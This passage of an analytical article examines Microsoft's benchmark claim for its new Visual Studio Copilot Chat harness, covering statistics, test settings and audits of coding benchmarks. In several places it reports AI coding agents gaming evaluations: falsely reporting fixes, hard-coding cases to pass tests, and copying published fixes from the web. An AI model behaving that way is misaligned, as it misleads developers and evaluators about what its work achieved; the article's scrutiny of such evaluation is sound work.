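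Microsoft made far fewer than 55 comparisons, presumably one for each model. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by the number of comparisons. With three models, the least favourable split of 54 to 33 would no longer be statistically significant, but a split of 31 to 10 would still be significant with 30 models.

This correction is too harsh, though, because it leaves out the other models' results. If the harness made no difference, each model would be about as likely to do worse in the new chat as to do better. With five models, for example, the chance that all five would do better is one in 32. (Abo Sheasha does not give the actual number of models.) The results are not fully independent, because the models attempted the same tasks, and a harness that happened to suit those tasks could have helped all of them. Still, a gain with every model is good evidence that the new harness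 was better on this benchmark.

The size of the gain is more doubtful. Luck usually contributes to the largest of several measurements, so if the .NET team ran GPT-5.6 Sol through the same tasks again, I would expect a gain somewhat below 21.

### How the team ran the test

The description of the test omits the number of attempts at each task. A single attempt is common because long agent sessions are expensive, and Mhatre and colleagues made only one per task for that reason. GitHub made five independent runs on benchmarks with fewer than 100 tasks and reported the best run. The 157-task test would have had one run under that rule, but the .NET team may not have followed it.

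Running each chat only once is a limited problem, because McNemar's test already allows for luck in a single attempt, as long as the team reported the run it happened to get. Picking the best of several runs could skew the result, particularly if the team did so for only one chat. Repeated runs would mainly narrow the range for the size of the gain. They would also show whether the new chat reliably fails certain tasks that the old one solved or was just unlucky once.

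It is also unclear how the team chose the tasks. Abo Sheasha writes that the team ran the chats on 157 "of its tasks", which implies that the benchmark contains more. The team may have left some out for ordinary reasons, such as projects that would not build on the test machines, but readers cannot check whether it fixed the list before it saw any results.

Mhatre and colleagues described in detail how they selected their tasks. They began with the 100 most popular C# projects on GitHub and kept those with at least 5,000 stars (users' bookmarks), recent activity and a working build. From each project they collected the 1,000 most recent pull requests, then kept those that developers had accepted, that referred to an issue and that changed the tests. They ran the tests on the original code, again with the new tests added, and a third time with the fix, and kept only tasks whose results went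 from pass to fail to pass. Two of the researchers then checked the remaining tasks by hand for vague descriptions and poor tests. This procedure favours popular, well-tested projects.

Microsoft may have used the same tasks while developing the harness, which is a likelier problem than selective reporting. GitHub evaluates the harness continuously on public and internal benchmarks, including some from large codebases inside Microsoft. If the .NET team's tasks were among them, GitHub's engineers could have found and fixed the faults that made those tasks fail, and the gain on unfamiliar issues would probably be smaller. Developers may equally have tuned the old chat on these tasks, in which case the test could understate the gain. Testing on tasks that neither team had seen would avoid this problem.

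Using the same model does not guarantee the same settings either. Many models have an adjustable reasoning effort, which controls how much they work through a problem before replying. In its comparisons with other companies' harnesses, GitHub set reasoning effort to medium for every agent, gave them all the same context size and a two-hour limit, and turned off web tools. Abo Sheasha does not list such settings. If the new chat used a higher reasoning effort by default, part of the gain would come from extra work by the model rather than the harness. Developers would still benefit, but they would pay for the extra work in credits.

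Web access could matter even more, because an agent with a search tool could find the accepted fix and copy it. The tasks come from real issues, and if a project is public, its fix is probably online. Nothing suggests that this happened, but a statement that the agents had no web access would have ruled it out.

The model's training data may also have included public fixes. That would have helped both chats, since they used the same model, so it is a stronger reason to doubt the 79% figure than to doubt the gap of 21 tasks. A company with private code should not expect Copilot to resolve four out of five of its issues.

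### Project types and other languages

The published totals combine desktop programs, cloud applications and old .NET Framework code, so they don't show whether a gain would help all C# developers or mainly those who work on one of these types.

The July test shows how uneven a gain can be. Microsoft divided its 152 tasks by the kind of prompt. On the 63 detailed prompts, Copilot completed 61 tasks both with the add-on and without it. All of the net gain of 20 came from vague prompts such as "Generate unit tests". Fifteen tasks asked for tests of a specific code change. The add-on succeeded on all 15 and plain Copilot on none, so these tasks account for three-quarters of the overall gain. A developer who writes detailed prompts would have learned nothing useful from the totals alone. Abo Sheasha's description of the November test has no such breakdown, either by project type or by difficulty.

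Abo Sheasha writes that Microsoft also tested the new engine on C++, Python and "a range of other languages", but gives no results and doesn't mention running the old chat on them. Those tests may only have checked that the engine works. Some improvement is reasonable to expect, because searching files and returning error messages are useful in any language. But on PowerShell, a language for automating Windows, the July add-on did worse than plain Copilot, succeeding on seven of ten tasks against eight. A difference of one task could easily be luck, and Microsoft itself warned against reading much into such small groups. C++ developers, who are a large part of Visual Studio's audience, have no figure to rely on.

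### Whether anyone has repeated the test

No outside group appears to have repeated the comparison. Windows Central reported Microsoft's figures without running its own test. The French programming site Developpez.com, in *Microsoft apporte une mise à jour majeure de Copilot Chat*, also attributed the tests to Microsoft.

Microsoft gave no test figures with the July preview, and Downie gave no new data on 24 November. The conference session that Abo Sheasha was due to give in July may have included more data.

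Abo Sheasha's description of the benchmark does not link to the tasks, which an outsider would need to repeat the test exactly. A company can have good reason to keep a benchmark private, because public tasks tend to end up in the training data of later models, which makes the benchmark less useful. But keeping it private also means that readers have to trust Microsoft about the choice of tasks, the settings and the marking.

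Somebody could repeat the test approximately. Mhatre and colleagues published their 150 C# tasks, the software they used to collect them and the records of their agents' runs. Version 18.11 of Visual Studio still has the old chat as its default, so a tester could install it on one computer and 18.12 on another, select the same model in both, and give each chat the same issues. This would take at least 300 sessions, and the tester would have to automate the chat window or type in the issues by hand. Most of the issues date from 2024 or earlier, so a current model's training data may include the fixes, which would make the totals hard to compare with Microsoft's. The tester could still publish the number of tasks that only one chat solved.

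## How much depends on the harness and how much on the model

Microsoft's argument for crediting the harness has four steps:

1. Both chats used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol.
2. The chats ran on different harnesses.
3. The new chat resolved 21 more of the 157 tasks.
4. Therefore the new harness caused the gain.

The conclusion follows only if nothing else that affects the score differed. Abo Sheasha's general rule, that the same model gets better results in a better harness, is nearly true by definition, because "better" can hardly mean anything else here. The rule doesn't show how much harnesses differ in practice, or whether a developer would gain more from a new harness or a new model.

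### What else may have differed

The two chats probably had different standing instructions and tools. Abo Sheasha's definition counts both as part of the harness, so a gain from either would support the argument. Whether the instructions or the tools produced any gain matters mostly to customers on the long-term channel, who keep the old chat. If a few sentences of instructions produced most of it, those customers could add similar ones to their own custom instructions.

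A test team can raise a model's reasoning effort without changing the harness. Snorkel AI, an AI data company, runs a leaderboard of 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, passed 31.6% of the checkpoints at extra-high effort and 29.1% at medium. The extra-high run passed five more checkpoints but cost nearly three times as much per checkpoint ($3.87 against $1.33). The two runs also used different versions of Codex. If GPT-5.6 Sol responds to effort similarly, a difference in effort would explain only a small part of Microsoft's 13-point gain.

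Web access could explain much more of the gain. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared harnesses on public bug-fixing tasks and at first let the agents use the internet. In 71% of the attempts with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent fetched the real fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access. If Microsoft's new chat could browse the web and the old one couldn't, copied fixes could account for the whole gain. Web access is therefore the setting most worth asking Microsoft about.

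The new chat may also have used more tokens. An agent that takes twice as many steps has more chances to notice a mistake, and the old chat might have done better with the same number of tokens. But stopping too early is a fault of the harness, so the new harness may produce its gain by using more tokens. More steps still don't guarantee a better result. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the median failed run had 1.6 to 2.0 times as much model output as the median successful run, presumably because agents work longest on the hardest tasks.

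The results may also depend on how well the testers connected each chat to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. Copilot Chat is a panel in a desktop program, so the .NET team needed some way to feed tasks into it and collect the edits. If this method worked less reliably for the old chat, the test would have counted failures that developers wouldn't see in normal use.

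### Microsoft's evaluation in Copilot Studio

In the 28 October post that announced the harness's new name, two weeks before the Visual Studio release, Microsoft (2026) also compared the harness with the Standard harness in Copilot Studio. On the same tasks, its pass rate was 10.8 percentage points higher than the Standard harness's with an OpenAI model and 22.1 points higher with an Anthropic model. Microsoft concluded that changing the model had little effect on pass rates, while changing the harness had a substantial effect.

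The two gains don't fit easily with the first half of that conclusion. The Anthropic model gained 11.3 points more than the OpenAI model, so the gap between them shifted by 11.3 points when the harness changed. If the models scored the same on the Standard harness, they were 11.3 points apart on the new one. Even in the case most favourable to the conclusion, where the OpenAI model led by 5.65 points on the Standard harness and trailed by 5.65 on the new one, the choice of model made a difference of more than 5 points on both.

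Microsoft also reported that after a failed tool call, agents on the new harness kept working on the problem in 84–91% of cases, compared with less than 7% on the Standard harness. They were more than seven times as likely to retry the failed tool successfully later in the conversation.

The footnotes make these figures somewhat weaker evidence. According to buckleyPLANET's *The Model Matters Less Than the Harness* (2026), the retry figures come from agents in everyday use, and a successful retry doesn't necessarily mean that the agent completed its task. Customers choose a harness to suit the job, so the agents on the two harnesses were probably doing different work. The pass rates come from "successful evaluation runs". This presumably means runs that finished without a technical fault, since the pass rate would be 100% if it meant runs that passed. If one harness crashed more often, leaving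 out the crashes would inflate its pass rate. buckleyPLANET's summary of the footnotes doesn't give the number of tasks or describe their content.

The baseline matters more than any of this. The Standard harness is for predictable agents that follow paths their builder set in advance. When a tool fails, such an agent often has no alternative, so the design partly explains a figure below 7%. Microsoft recommends the new harness for work that combines reasoning with action, such as an accounts payable agent that reads invoices, matches them to purchase orders and looks for missing information. If the evaluation used such work, Microsoft tested the Standard harness on tasks it was not designed for.

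The evaluation tested business agents and did not involve repairing C# code in Visual Studio. It is still evidence that changing the harness can add 10 or 20 points when the old one is poorly suited to the work.

The agents on the new harness made nearly twice as many model calls, yet the net cost of processing their input fell by 15–21%. Microsoft attributes this to caching. Each call repeats most of the previous prompt, and model providers charge less for text they have recently processed. Microsoft's figures imply that the input for each call cost a little over 40% of what it had before. The saving doesn't account for the cost of the models' output, which providers usually price higher and which may well have increased with the extra calls.

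Christian Buckley, who runs buckleyPLANET and more than 30 AI bots, had a similar experience. Changing how the bots retried, remembered and started work affected their results much more than swapping models did. Buckley still advises treating Microsoft's numbers as a hypothesis to test.

### Copilot against Claude Code and Codex

On 25 June, GitHub had published a comparison in which the harness made little difference. It compared the Copilot CLI, which uses the harness that Visual Studio later adopted, with the model makers' own products. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, that was Anthropic's Claude Code, and for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, it was OpenAI's Codex CLI.

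GitHub used five benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 bug-fixing tasks from Python projects, and SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks that need broader changes. SkillsBench tests whether agents use packaged instructions well, TerminalBench 2.0 covers work on the command line, and Win-Hill is an internal benchmark that runs in Windows. GitHub gave the agents equivalent settings. The table shows how often Copilot resolved more or fewer tasks than the model maker's harness.

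| Benchmark | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | More | More | Fewer | Fewer |
| SWE-bench Pro | Slightly fewer | More | More | More |
| SkillsBench | Fewer | Fewer | More | More |
| Win-Hill | Equal or more | Equal or more | Equal or more | Equal or more |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | More | More | Fewer | Equal |

Copilot resolved fewer tasks in 6 of the 20 comparisons and at least as many in the other 14. GitHub describes the results as "effective parity" because the differences are no larger than the variation it expects between runs. Copilot used fewer tokens in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The exceptions were the two GPT models on SWE-bench Verified, where it used 7% and 4% more.

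In a separate analysis of TerminalBench, GitHub wrote that Copilot never completed fewer tasks than a competitor, but the table shows it behind with GPT-5.4. The separate analysis used different settings and kept more of each product's defaults. For the table, GitHub reported the best of five runs on small benchmarks, including TerminalBench, which has 89 tasks. A change in settings or in the reporting rule can therefore reverse the order of two closely matched harnesses.

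GitHub has a commercial interest in this result, because it sells access to many companies' models and customers might fear that each model works best in its maker's own product. But GitHub controlled more settings than most vendors do, and it published a result in which its own harness didn't come first.

### How much a rerun changes

Judging whether two harnesses are on par requires knowing how much one harness's results vary from run to run. Liu and Han designed their study to compare the differences between harnesses with this variation. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode (an open-source competitor) and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a command line and almost nothing else. They then reran many of these combinations unchanged.

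On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness typically altered the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as running the same harness again. Changing the model altered 26%. The same model also tended to edit much the same files in different harnesses, while different models did so less often.

A single run can also show a difference that another run doesn't. With one DeepSeek model, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in their first runs on a larger set of 445 tasks. In the second runs, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

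*Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, cites an analysis by the AI company AI21 of more than 200,000 benchmark runs. Even with the same model and harness, pass rates varied materially with the computing resources given to each container and with the random seed, the number that sets the run's random choices.

Liu and Han's 13% allows a rough estimate of how much GitHub's best-of-five rule raises a score. If two runs on TerminalBench's 89 tasks disagree on 13% of them, the best of five runs will on average be about 3 points above a typical run. Most of this increase cancels out if GitHub applied the rule to both harnesses, but not if one harness's scores vary more between runs, because more variation puts its best score further above its average.

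At the same rate, two runs of the same chat on Microsoft's 157 tasks would typically differ by four or five resolved tasks. The gain of 21 is far larger than that, and larger than nearly all the differences Liu and Han measured between finished products, so it needs some explanation.

### Catching up with other harnesses

The most likely explanation is that the old Visual Studio chat was behind other harnesses. Suppose that Codex, with GPT-5.6 Sol, would also resolve about 124 of Microsoft's 157 tasks. The new chat would then be 21 tasks ahead of the old one and level with Codex, and Microsoft's result would be consistent with GitHub's. The November upgrade would have brought Visual Studio up to the standard that users of VS Code and the Copilot CLI already had.

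Independent tests from 2026 support this reading, because they mostly find small differences between established harnesses. Liu and Han found an average gap of 0.2 points between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across four models on the larger set of tasks, even though Claude Code begins each call with about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, while mini-SWE-agent uses about 800.

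*Does your harness matter more than your model?*, by the Belgian research centre imec, compares Claude Code, Codex and a smaller harness called Pi on 64 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Each harness resolved between 28 and 33 tasks with each of two models. One model cost about twice as much to run in Claude Code or Pi as in Codex. The agents had web access, so some may have found the published fixes, which would have made the harnesses look more alike than they are.

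*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested three open-source harnesses with two models on 50 tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and chance could easily explain all but the largest gap. The number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, although part of this may come from the harnesses counting tokens differently. Agents in the Goose harness tended to stop when they were stuck, while those in OpenHands more often submitted a plausible but wrong solution. Developers can therefore face different problems with two harnesses that have the same pass rate.

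Two further studies compared the effects of the harness and the model. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) tested agents on 65 tasks that involved making software run faster. The best model beat the worst by 12.7 points on average, and none of the differences between harnesses was statistically significant. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the task explained 32% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%.

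The model's 2.7%, which looks surprisingly low, depends on which models are compared. Princeton HAL's *Claude Code* reports scores from 42% to 78% for Claude Code with four models from 2025 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research. Three models of similar strength would have produced a much narrower range. Likewise, a comparison of good harnesses cannot show how much a bad one lowers scores.

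Liu and Han's exceptions suggest how a harness falls behind. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, likely because of a limit on the length of a single reply. When a reply reached the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. OpenCode failed 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way. Raising the limit seemed to help, but the improvement was not statistically significant. One or two problems like this in the old Visual Studio chat could produce a 13-point difference even if nothing else was wrong with it.

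The same harness can perform well with a different model, so a gap between harnesses measured with one model may not appear with another. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks, and the lead held in both runs.

Some researchers have found much larger effects. Liu and Han cite two comparisons in which harnesses' scores differed by 23.8 and 27.4 points, mostly from single runs. In Lewis's comparison, changing only how the harness handled a long conversation raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72, a gain of 17 points. The new version shortened old tool results as the prompt filled up and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. But Lewis limited the model to about 20,000 tokens at a time, roughly a sixth of what an average Copilot call contained in June, and a harness has the most influence when it must leave out most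 of what the model could use.

The catching-up explanation is also open to doubt. Most tasks in the best-known of these benchmarks are in Python. A C# repair in a large solution may depend more on how well a harness searches and builds, so the parity GitHub found may not hold for such repairs. Running Codex or Claude Code on the same 157 tasks would test this directly. Until somebody does, developers who already use one of those products have little reason to expect the new Visual Studio chat to resolve more of their issues.

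### Whether stronger models gain less

Models newer than GPT-5.6 Sol are already in use, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. If a strong model can work around a poor harness, the gain from the upgrade should shrink as models improve.

Several results fit this expectation. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collected published scores for the same model in different harnesses. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, ranged from 23.2% to 38.8%. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, which the survey groups together, ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. A chart in R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) shows two scores from different test setups for each of three later Claude models, and each pair differs by about 1 to 4 points. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 to 38 of the 45 hardest tasks in all three harnesses.

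This gap narrows partly because a stronger model fails less often, so a harness has fewer failures to prevent. In the survey, the gap in points between the best and worst harness was more than two-thirds smaller for the Claude models than for GPT-4o. But the share of the worst harness's failures that the best one avoided fell only from about 20% to about 16%.

The same could happen in Visual Studio. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the new chat had 39% fewer failures than the old one. If a stronger model resolved 140 of the 157 tasks in the old chat, the same proportional improvement would turn about 7 of its 17 failures into successes. A gain of 7 tasks would look much less impressive than the 21 gained with GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the harness would be preventing the same share of failures.

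A better model may guess the contents of a file that a search missed, but it can't make up for every harness fault, such as the terminal that didn't start waiting commands. Strong models may gain more than weaker ones from some features, such as subagents. On R&D World's chart, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 88.8 by itself and 91.9 in a mode that uses several agents.

In Microsoft's test, any models weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol gained no more than it did, so the results don't show that weaker models gain more. In Copilot Studio, one model gained twice as much as the other, but Microsoft's post identifies them only by company, so it isn't clear whether the stronger or the weaker model gained more.

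On this evidence, a better harness will probably help developers who use a stronger model resolve some extra tasks, but fewer than 21 in 157. The gain could be larger on harder work. A model that resolves nearly everything in Microsoft's benchmark may still fail half of a company's most difficult issues, which leaves more failures that a better harness could prevent.

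## Mistakes that passing tests do not reveal

Windows Central promised fewer AI coding mistakes in its headline, but Microsoft counted resolved tasks. A task can count as resolved even if the code contains mistakes that the tests don't detect.

A coding mistake is anything in an agent's change, or in its description of the change, that a developer who understood the request would want corrected before accepting the work. Mistakes range from ones that stop the program from compiling to ones that go unnoticed for a year.

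| Mistake | Does Microsoft's rule detect it? |
|---|---|
| The code does not compile | Yes, if the tests use that part of the solution |
| The code fails a test | Yes |
| The code passes but misreads the request | Only if a test covers the difference |
| The code has a security flaw | Only if a test imitates the attack |
| The change is needless or hard to maintain | No |
| The agent reports a success it did not achieve | No |

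The last row matters most for the tasks that Copilot fails. Microsoft's rule covers only the code, not the accompanying message, so an agent that reports failure gets the same mark as one that wrongly reports a fix. A developer who believes the false report may release the bug to customers. The new chat left 33 tasks unresolved, and the totals don't show how often it claimed success on them.

### A wrong change that passes and a right one that fails

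Take a garage that keeps its customer records in a C# program. The staff complain that a search finds nobody if they accidentally type a space after the customer's name. The program looks for an exact match:

```csharp
public Customer? Find(string name)
{
    return customers.FirstOrDefault(c => c.Name == name);
}
```

An agent adds one line at the top of this method:

```csharp
name = name.Replace(" ", "");
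```

The project has two tests of the search, one without the stray space and one with it:

```csharp
Assert.NotNull(search.Find("Okafor"));
Assert.NotNull(search.Find("Okafor "));
```

Only the test without the space passed before the change. Both pass now, so the task is resolved. But the new line removes every space in the name, including those in the middle. A search for "Ann Lee" worked before, but now it looks for "AnnLee" and finds nobody. The agent should have written `name = name.Trim();`, which removes spaces only at the ends.

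A strong model would probably avoid a slip this obvious, but subtler ones are possible in large solutions. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives the example of a bug in two places when the request mentions only one. If the garage's booking screen has its own copy of the search, an agent could fix the customer screen and pass every test but leave the same bug in the booking screen.

Tests can also reject good work. Say the garage's own developer had fixed the search by putting the trimming in a new method, `CleanName`, and had written a test for that method:

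```csharp
Assert.Equal("Okafor", CustomerSearch.CleanName("Okafor "));
```

An agent that has seen only the staff's complaint adds `name.Trim()` to `Find`, and the search works. But its code has no `CleanName` method, so the test doesn't compile and the task stays unresolved. In C#, one missing name stops the whole test project from compiling, so unrelated tests in that project can't run either.

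### Two audits of public benchmarks

A problem much like the `CleanName` one appeared in SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks GitHub used to compare Copilot's harness with Claude Code and Codex. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The task asks for diagrams that show the types of a program's values. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so many valid solutions fail.

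OpenAI audited the 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in about 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In about 49, the tests required details of the code that a correct solution didn't need. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description didn't mention. One of these came from SymPy, a mathematics library whose developers had fixed three bugs together. The tests checked all three fixes, but the description mentioned only one of the bugs.

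OpenAI audited tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% rate of flawed tasks cannot be applied to all of SWE-bench Verified. The 82 flawed tasks it found are about 16% of the benchmark, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover 362 of the tasks.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for certain tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, including one whose tests required a parameter called `edit_only`. The description didn't require that parameter, but in its written reasoning the model recalled it from a later version of the software. This makes the overly strict tests more misleading, because a model can pass by remembering the original fix while another that works out an equally good one fails.

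Looking at tasks that models fail is a good way to find tests that reject correct work, but not tests that accept incorrect work, which are the greater worry for anyone relying on Copilot's 124 successes.

In July 2026, OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended in February as a replacement. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents and a researcher reviewed these and confirmed 200. In a separate review, with five engineers per task, engineers marked 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

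Most of the flaws again made tasks unfairly hard. But for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The review with AI agents found this problem in 4.1% of tasks. The garage's two tests would belong in this group.

OpenAI attributes such flaws to the way these benchmarks are made. Developers write issues for colleagues who can ask what they meant, and they write tests to check one particular fix. Neither was meant to test a model that sees only the issue. The .NET team also built its benchmark from real issues, and if it used the projects' own tests, the benchmark may have the same flaws.

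If OpenAI's rates applied to the 157 tasks, about 26 (16%) would have serious flaws, which could account for most of the new chat's 33 failures. Both chats would then be better than their scores. Between 6 and 15 tasks (4.1% to 9.4%) would have tests that let an incomplete fix pass, so some of the 124 successes might not be real repairs. The .NET team may have chosen its tasks more carefully than the makers of the public benchmarks did, but Abo Sheasha doesn't mention an audit.

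Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that nobody should publish a benchmark score without an "audit trail". This would include the results of any manual review, any unstated requirements in the tests, the steps taken against leaked solutions, and a separate score for any cleaner part of the benchmark. Ganhotra wants companies to meet the same standard with their internal benchmarks, which would include Microsoft's. Few do. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, for example, it reported 73.1% on its internal Expert-SWE test but disclosed nothing about the tasks or how it had vetted them.

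An audit trail would help readers judge whether the 124 changes do what was requested in the issues, but it would not show whether the code is good.

### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

Established software projects have maintainers who decide which changes to accept. They can reject a change that works, for instance because it duplicates existing code or rearranges six files to fix a fault in one.

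Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around whether a project's maintainer would accept a change. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) say that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks and marking criteria from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are "blockers", which a change must satisfy before a maintainer would accept it. A change that misses any blocker scores zero. The other criteria, such as readability, raise or lower the score of a change that satisfies every blocker.

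The marking tries to avoid both errors in the garage example. To stop bad changes from passing, each task's author plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a deliberately wrong solution accepted, then tightens the criteria if it succeeds. To stop good changes from failing, an AI tool can adapt the tests to the names the agent chose, so a missing `CleanName` need not make them fail. The benchmark also checks tests that the agent wrote by running them on the old code, where they should fail because the bug is still present.

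One task shows how a change can work and still fail review. It requires a C++ program to print every warning through a single function, `LOG_WARNING`. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the other lines straight to the error output. Users would see the same text as if every line had gone through the function. But if a developer later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the first line of each long warning will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. The maintainer treated this as a blocker. Other maintainers might have approved the change with a comment, and a benchmark of this kind inevitably reflects some of its maintainers' taste.

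The October version, FrontierCode 2.0, is harder than version 1.1. Its reference solutions change 67% more files, and its tasks have 43% more blockers. Cognition also put more weight on "thoroughness", which covers requirements that an agent should be able to infer from the request and the existing code. The table gives each model's score at its best reasoning effort.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Difference in points |
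|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

If a model scores 45.5%, maintainers would accept at least 45.5% of its changes, and probably somewhat more. For example, a model would get that score if half of its attempts satisfied all the blockers and those attempts earned 91% of the available marks on average.

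Subtracting these scores from Copilot's 79% would not show how many of its resolved tasks a maintainer would reject, because the tasks differ, Cognition made its own deliberately hard, and its table leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol. Measuring this directly requires maintainers to review changes that have already passed a benchmark's tests. Lu and colleagues cite experiments in which models with high scores on the older benchmarks often produced changes that human maintainers would not accept. How often this happens on Microsoft's C# tasks is unknown.

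Cognition sells an agent and advertises its understanding of what developers want, so it has an interest in a benchmark that makes ordinary tests look inadequate. It keeps the tasks private, and an AI model does some of the marking for code quality. Its best-known accuracy claim is also unclear, because Lu and colleagues describe the same 81% figure both as a reduction in wrongly accepted solutions compared with SWE-Bench Pro and as a reduction in all marking errors compared with "other leading benchmarks".

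### Security flaws

Ordinary tests are especially weak on security, because they check what happens when people use a program as intended. Suppose the garage moves its records to a database, and an agent writes the new search like this:

```csharp
var sql = "SELECT * FROM Customers WHERE Name = '" + name.Trim() + "'";
```

The search finds Ann Lee, and it finds Okafor with or without the stray space. But the program inserts the user's text directly into a database command. Someone who types a quotation mark followed by further database code can change the command and, for example, list every customer. Programmers call this SQL injection. The standard remedy is to send the name separately from the command, so that the database treats it only as data. The vulnerable and corrected versions pass the same tests unless one of those tests imitates the attack.

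Maintainers miss security flaws as well. While checking the tasks for FrontierCode 2.0, one of Cognition's agents found a vulnerability in a fix that a project's developers had written. Cognition reported it to the maintainer after a human review. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution now differs from the project's original fix, partly because Cognition's reviewers kept finding cases that the original didn't handle. Acceptance by a maintainer is a stricter standard than passing the tests, but it doesn't guarantee that the code is correct.

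Version 2.0 includes tasks that ask for security repairs. A high score on those would show only that an agent can fix a vulnerability when someone points it out. Microsoft's totals don't show whether either chat introduces new vulnerabilities during unrelated work, such as repairing a search box.

### Whether tests can still rank two harnesses

Microsoft can reasonably answer most of this criticism by pointing out that both chats faced the same tests, which gave the same result for the same code no matter who wrote it. Maintainers are less consistent, since two can disagree about a change and one can be stricter on some days than on others. If the tests are too lenient, they are too lenient for both chats, so they can still show which harness is better even if they exaggerate the quality of both.

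The arithmetic supports this reply over a wide range. If a careful reviewer would accept 70% of the resolved changes from each chat, the old chat has about 72 acceptable changes and the new one about 87. The lead shrinks from 21 to 15 but doesn't disappear, and the same holds for any other percentage that applies equally to both chats. For the lead to vanish, the new chat's changes would have to be noticeably worse on average. If reviewers accepted 60% of the old chat's 103, they would have to accept only 50% of the new chat's 124 to produce a tie at 62. (This leaves out good changes that the tests wrongly rejected.)

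Flawed tests that neither chat can pass are even less of a problem for the comparison, because they lower both totals equally and do not change the difference of 21.

The reply fails when one harness is better at satisfying tests than at meeting the request, which can happen without any intention to cheat. For example, if the new harness lets the agent read the garage's test for `CleanName` and the old one doesn't, the new chat could pass by adding a method with the name the test uses, while an equally good repair from the old chat fails. The totals would then show a gain that the garage's staff would never notice.

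Persistence can have a similar effect. An agent that can see a failing test and keeps editing until the test passes will sometimes write code that passes the test but handles few other cases. In the worst case, it adds a special rule for the name "Okafor". A less persistent agent would have left the task unresolved, and the developer would at least have known that the search still needed work. Vats and Golev saw a similar contrast between the Goose and OpenHands harnesses.

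A benchmark without a developer also gives no credit for asking a sensible question. The garage didn't say whether the search should ignore capitalization too. An agent that asks a developer may avoid a second repair, but in an unattended test it gets no answer, so a harness that pushes the model to guess and continue will probably score higher.

Some evaluators now check how an agent passed as well as whether it did. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* includes 132 FrontierCode tasks and uses a scanner and an AI judge to look for prohibited access to solutions. An attempt that would otherwise pass scores zero if the agent looked at a prohibited solution. The site reports how often this happens.

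A different marking standard can change how agents rank, even when none of them cheat. SWE-2 ranked third of the eight models on FrontierCode 1.1, 2.4 points ahead of Grok 4.7, but sixth on version 2.0, 4.7 points behind Grok. The tasks changed along with the criteria, so stricter marking may not fully explain the drop. The top two models kept their places, which suggests that rankings are less reliable when scores are close.

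The reply probably holds for Copilot. Both chats used the same model, and Liu and Han found that a model tends to edit much the same files whichever harness runs it, so a large drop in code quality would be surprising. The new chat will therefore likely produce more acceptable changes as well as more passing ones, but the increase in acceptable changes may well be smaller than 21.

Microsoft could check this without building another benchmark. Experienced C# developers could review a sample of the 227 passing changes from its test without knowing which chat wrote each one. Pairs of changes for tasks that both chats resolved would be the most informative, because the test scores them as ties.

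## Whether developers save time and money

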